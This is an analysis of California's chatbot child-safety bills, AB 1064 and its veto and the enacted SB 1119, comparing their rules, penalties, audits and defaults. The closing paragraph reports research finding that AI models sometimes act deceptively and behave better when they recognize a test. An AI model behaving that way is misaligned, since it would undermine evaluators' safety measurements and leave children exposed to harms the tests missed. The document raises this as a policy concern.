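Specific social media remedies don't work well for chatbots. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes a proposed settlement that would give users under 18 a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. Meta would also hide like counts from them and let them choose a feed not personalized by an algorithm. Chatbots usually have no likes or feed. A time limit could reduce dependence, but it would not stop a chatbot from giving a suicidal child dangerous advice before the limit was reached. Experts interviewed for ABC News' *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (2026) also thought the settlement's protections would be hard to apply to AI.

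Bauer-Kahan's bills reflect this difference. AB 56 treated danger as based mainly on hours of use, whereas the final AB 1064 addressed what a chatbot might say or do. She used the example of social media to argue for acting early on chatbots, but proposed a different remedy.

Some advocates think the differences make chatbots more dangerous. A CalMatters commentary (2025) argued that social media shows teenagers generally available videos, while a companion chatbot holds private, one-on-one conversations that evolve as real ones do. Billen warned that AI "could become far more dangerous for children than social media ever was." This is plausible for a child in crisis, because the chatbot can respond to each confession and no one else is there to notice. For children in general, the claim is a forecast, and Hinduja says researchers still cannot say with confidence how different kinds of AI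 use affect young people's development.

The premise that companies will not correct themselves also needs adjusting for AI. OpenAI introduced teen accounts in August 2026, about four years after launching ChatGPT, while Meta introduced them 12 years after buying Instagram. ABC News suggests that scrutiny of social media may have pushed AI companies to act sooner, which would mean outside pressure works. The record of parental tools on social media is less encouraging. When Lowenthal asked at the AB 56 hearing how many parents used them, Hoffman had no figures. The committee's 2026 background paper reports that fewer than 1% of minors on Discord and Snapchat had a parent using the monitoring tools, and that one study found 64% of Meta's safety tools ineffective.

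Chatbot companies have one advantage over social networks in fixing their products. A social network has to moderate what millions of people post, but a chatbot company trains the system that writes every reply and can test how it responds to a suicidal teenager before any teenager uses it.

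## Safe by design: the rule, the veto and the 2026 law

Bauer-Kahan's demand that chatbots be "safe by design" depends on companies' control over their own systems. She treats a companion chatbot as a product and wants its maker to deal with the dangers before a child uses it. In September 2025 she told Lima-Strong that AB 1064 would require chatbots released to children to be safe by design, meaning "that they do not do the most harmful things."

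Warnings and parental controls work only if a parent or child acts on them, whereas her rule would have required the company to act. AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), an archived copy of the bill's final text, gives the reasoning in its opening findings. They attribute the harm to design choices, such as making a chatbot constantly available and affirming, and call giving children inadequately protected chatbots "a reckless social experiment." If companies chose the harmful features, they can choose others. This argument is persuasive for features such as unsolicited messages and weaker for individual replies, which developers influence through training but do not write.

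### What AB 1064 required

The committee's analysis after the veto, *Governor's Veto* (Tosney, 2025), explains that the final bill drew its definition of a companion chatbot from a New York law, to keep the two states' rules similar. The definition covered a generative AI system that simulated a sustained, humanlike relationship by doing all of the following:

- keeping information from earlier sessions to personalize the conversation and encourage more of it
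- asking emotional questions that the user had not prompted
- keeping up a dialogue about matters personal to the user

The bill excluded customer-service bots, businesses' internal tools and systems "solely designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

An operator could not offer a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of any of these behaviors:

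- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- offering mental health therapy without a licensed professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
- encouraging the child to harm others or do something illegal, including creating child sexual abuse material
- having erotic or sexually explicit interactions with the child
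- putting validation of the user's beliefs or desires ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety
- pursuing engagement in a way that overrides the safeguards against the other five

Liability under this rule would have depended on the product rather than on any particular incident. The attorney general could have sued before any child was hurt, and trying hard to prevent the behavior would not have been a defense for the company.

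The bill's age assurance rule would have been lenient at first. Until January 1, 2027, a company would have had to treat users as children only if it actually knew that they were. From then on, it would have had to treat every user as a child unless it had reasonably determined otherwise, so it would no longer have benefited from not asking users' ages.

The final bill kept the first version's penalty of $25,000 per violation and the right to sue over actual harm. Families could have sought punitive damages as well as compensation.

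### A worked example

Suppose, as an illustration, a chatbot has a million conversations a day with minors and gives one of the listed replies once in every 100,000 conversations. It would give ten such replies a day, or 3,650 a year.

A company that had measured the rate could predict the ten replies a day about as well as it could predict its traffic. On a literal reading of the bill, the chatbot is therefore foreseeably capable of the behavior, and no child may use it. This would be true even if the company made the replies a hundred times rarer, because it would still expect one every ten days. A court might have read "foreseeably" more generously, but the bill set no acceptable rate.

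Testing could not have solved this, because it can show that a failure is rare but not that an open-ended chatbot is incapable of it. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 test conversations without a failure. To be equally confident of less than one bad reply a year at this volume, it would need about 1.1 billion. The test conversations would also have to resemble what children actually say.

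The operator could still have run a second AI system to check each reply before the child saw it. If that system had caught 99% of the bad replies, one would have got through every ten days. The operator could also have confined the chatbot to schoolwork or limited the length of conversations, since safety measures weaken in long ones, according to the bill's findings.

A company could also have taken its chatbot outside the bill by switching off memory for minors or stopping the chatbot from asking unprompted emotional questions, because the definition required all three features. This would have been much less drastic than excluding minors, but it exposes a gap in the bill, since a chatbot without memory can still give a suicidal child dangerous advice.

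Excluding minors would have been the safest choice legally, because the penalties were hard to predict. If a court counted each bad reply as a violation, the penalty in the example would have been $250,000 a day. But the bill prohibited making the chatbot available to a child, so a court might have counted each child as a violation instead. With 100,000 young users, the penalty would then have been $2.5 billion.

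The answer also depends on which of the listed replies the chatbot gives. Bauer-Kahan's refusal to accept "rare" as good enough is easy to defend if the chatbot encourages ten children a day to hurt themselves. But if it flatters ten children at the expense of accuracy, a ban looks disproportionate. Most chatbots probably flatter users this way far more often than once in 100,000 conversations, given what Cheng and colleagues found about sycophancy.

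### The objections

A coalition led by the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) argued that AB 1064 was a ban in practice. In a letter reproduced in *Governor's Veto*, the coalition said that the bill's definition covered general-purpose chatbots and that it was unclear how to comply without shutting out everyone under 18. Students would then lose customized tutors, translation tools and help with learning languages, it argued. Committee staff agreed that the definition covered general-purpose chatbots.

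The worked example supports the coalition on compliance, at least for any chatbot that kept all three features. The coalition's claim that the bill would also "break" the underlying models for adults was less convincing, because companies can run different settings or even different models for minors, and Character.AI was already doing so.

The coalition also argued that the listed behaviors depend on context. Weight-loss tips that help most teenagers might encourage disordered eating in one with an eating disorder, and the chatbot would not know about the disorder unless the user mentioned it. Bauer-Kahan could answer that giving information on request is not the same as encouraging an illness. But the company would have had to rely on a court to make that distinction after a child had been harmed.

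The rule on validating beliefs was the most vulnerable to criticism. The coalition asked what a chatbot should tell a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real. Under a literal reading of the bill, a kind answer would count as putting the child's belief ahead of factual accuracy. The coalition's other example, a child asking whether a sick parent will die, is weaker, because a chatbot can be gentle and decline to predict without saying anything false. Critics quoted in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) said that companies and regulators would also have to decide what counts as fact.

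The free speech objection is that minors have a First Amendment right to receive information. The industry groups made this argument in CCIA's *Floor Alert*, a letter against an earlier version of the bill. They cited *Brown v. EMA*, the 2011 case in which the Supreme Court struck down California's restrictions on selling violent video games to minors, and accused the legislature of again acting on "evidence-free moral concerns."

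In *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), their July analysis of the later bill, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took up the constitutional question. They relied partly on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that an AI system has no more speech rights than a toaster, but that restricting its output might violate people's rights. They also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion, in a 2024 social media case, that constitutional protection may weaken as a system's choices become more remote from any human's.

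Most of this concerns whether the company is speaking, which does not settle what a child is entitled to hear. Staff said only that it was unclear whether courts would extend children's right to information to machine-generated text. Their better argument was that an adult who said such things to a child would probably face criminal or civil liability. That is true of sexual grooming or encouraging suicide, but not of flattery, since adults may legally tell teenagers what they want to hear. The free speech objection is therefore serious for AB 1064's rule on validation and much weaker for its rules on self-harm and sex.

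No court ruled on these arguments, because the bill never became law. But the threat of litigation was real. Lecher (2026) reported in *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court* that Meta, TikTok and Google were suing to stop a separate California law on addictive features for children.

### The veto and her reply

Newsom agreed with Bauer-Kahan about the harm, and his veto message called the interactions her bill targeted "abhorrent." But he thought its restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He argued that adolescents need to learn how AI works and how to check its output for bias and misinformation, and that California could not prepare them for a future full of AI by keeping them away from it.

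Bauer-Kahan told Axios that the bill had targeted "the most harmful characteristics of chatbots, including erotica and addictive engagement." She said educational tools and other safe, beneficial uses would have remained. She also offered to discuss a version that struck the right balance while keeping AI for children safe by design.

Her reply holds for a tutoring program designed and marketed solely for research help, because the bill excluded such programs. It is less reassuring about ChatGPT, which many teenagers use for schoolwork but OpenAI sells for many purposes. Teenagers' access to a product like that would have depended on whether the company chose to redesign it for minors or exclude them.

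Newsom's prediction was therefore plausible, but it might not have come true. Character.AI barred minors later that month though no law required it, which suggests other companies might have done the same under threat of large penalties. OpenAI had more reason to keep its young users, and switching off memory for them would have been a small sacrifice. Newsom's point about education is also weaker than it sounds, because a teenager can learn to spot misinformation without a chatbot that remembers their troubles and asks how they are feeling. His message gave better reasons to change the bill's test than to abandon the bill.

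### Adam's Law as enacted

By March 2026, Bauer-Kahan was emphasizing the benefits of chatbots more. In *Assemblymembers Bauer-Kahan and Wicks, and Senator Padilla, Introduce Legislation to Protect Children*, which Senator Steve Padilla issued jointly with the other two, she said that chatbots "can be powerful tools for learning" and that children should be ready for "the AI future." She still called making AI safe by design an obligation.

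The law's final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), differs from AB 1064 mainly in what it requires of companies. Most of the duties in SB 1119 begin on July 1, 2027.

| | AB 1064 (vetoed) | SB 1119 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those that do all three things in the definition | Those capable of meeting a user's social needs |
| Main duty | Keep the chatbot from children unless it is "not foreseeably capable" of six behaviors | Take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of output |
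| Checks before release | None specified | Risk assessment, with independent audits later |
| Public penalties | $25,000 per violation | Per affected child, up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one |
| Private lawsuits | Actual and punitive damages | Actual damages, with minimum levels of harm and no mention of punitive damages |

Under SB 1119, a prosecutor in the worked example would have to show that the company's precautions were unreasonable, and ten bad replies a day would not be enough on their own to prove that. A company that had tested the chatbot, screened its replies and fixed the failures it found might not have broken any rule. If a court did find negligence, and the replies had reached ten different children, the maximum penalty for that day would be $50,000.

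Bauer-Kahan's bill survived mostly in its list of harmful outputs. The list still covers self-harm, disordered eating, sexual material, amateur therapy and discouraging a child from seeking help. It adds simulated romantic interest, claims of a special understanding of the child, encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and advice on hiding its use from parents.

The new wording also addresses some of the complaints about vagueness. It defines disordered eating by widely adopted clinical standards. It replaces the rule about factual accuracy with one against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context," so the question about Santa no longer arises. The June version used "excessively sycophantic," which the industry coalition called subjective. "Disproportionate" still requires judgment, but a company can test for excessive praise more easily than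 it can decide every question of fact.

The industry won no concessions on coverage. SB 1119 uses SB 243's definition, which is broader than AB 1064's and includes general-purpose chatbots. TechNet objected that a 17-year-old using a productivity assistant for schoolwork would face the same limits as a user of a companion app. The objection is fair, but it matters less now that a company can comply without excluding that student.

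The 2026 law includes a weaker form of Bauer-Kahan's principle that safety work should come before release. Before offering a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must evaluate the risks to children, document its methods and take steps that reasonably reduce the risks it finds, but the chatbot does not have to reach a set score.

Audits may be the stronger check. A company must have its first independent audit by January 1, 2029, and another every two years after that. From 2029, new chatbots and major updates that raise the risk to children will also need an audit before public release. But companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which may leave out many dedicated companion apps. The attorney general and the public receive only audit summaries, though the attorney general can demand a full report for cause.

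SB 1119 also gives parents a role that AB 1064 did not. By default, a child's chatbot has no memory of past conversations, sends no push notifications, and limits the child to one hour per session and two hours a day. The memory rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds if the company has effective safeguards. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, and the rules on harmful outputs apply whatever the parent chooses. The defaults fit Bauer-Kahan's principle well, since a child whose parents do nothing keeps the strictest settings.

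If a company finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, and it may do the latter without alerting the parent. If it later learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. This later notice would help parents in Garcia's position learn what happened, but it would come too late to prevent the harm.

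Eichen and Leong note that companies must either determine every user's age or apply the child protections to everyone. Companies will mostly rely on a signal from the user's device. A parent sets up the device so that the signal gives the child's age bracket without identifying the child. This avoids making every user upload identification, but a child who borrows a parent's laptop could look like an adult.

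Families can sue over failures in crisis response, default settings, notices or measures against harmful outputs, but not over a missing risk assessment or audit. A claim for emotional harm requires serious distress, and a claim for financial harm must exceed $1,000. The law leaves other legal duties in place, so families can still bring product liability suits like the one over Setzer's death.

An earlier 2026 version of SB 1119 was closer to Bauer-Kahan's original rule. According to bill summaries collected by CalMatters Digital Democracy (2026), it required companies to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of specified harms to minors, and it let families seek punitive damages. Legislators removed both provisions before the final vote. The general duty would have been a sensible compromise, since it covered the safety of the product itself without demanding perfection.

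In the Children's Advocacy Institute's *SB 1119 and AB 2023* (2026), an April letter to the three legislators, Ed Howard opposed the bills as introduced because they did not prohibit chatbots from posing as a child's friend. The bills barred a chatbot from claiming to be human, but Howard pointed out that it could admit to being a machine and still say, "I am your friend." The enacted law partly meets this objection with its rules on romance, emotional reliance and claims of a special relationship, but it does not prohibit simulated friendship outright.

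Howard also objected that the bills counted psychological harm only if it was "severe," and asked whether California would let a toymaker cause children non-severe burns. The final law keeps that limit in its risk assessments, but a company must take measures against the listed outputs whether or not the harm is severe.

Howard's last objection was that the tests could be unreliable. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research have found that AI models sometimes act deceptively and may behave better when they recognize a test. A company could therefore measure one bad reply in 100,000 conversations when the true rate among children was much higher. Howard wanted the law to require companies to check for this behavior. SB 1119 requires them to describe how they evaluate their chatbots, but it does not mention this problem.
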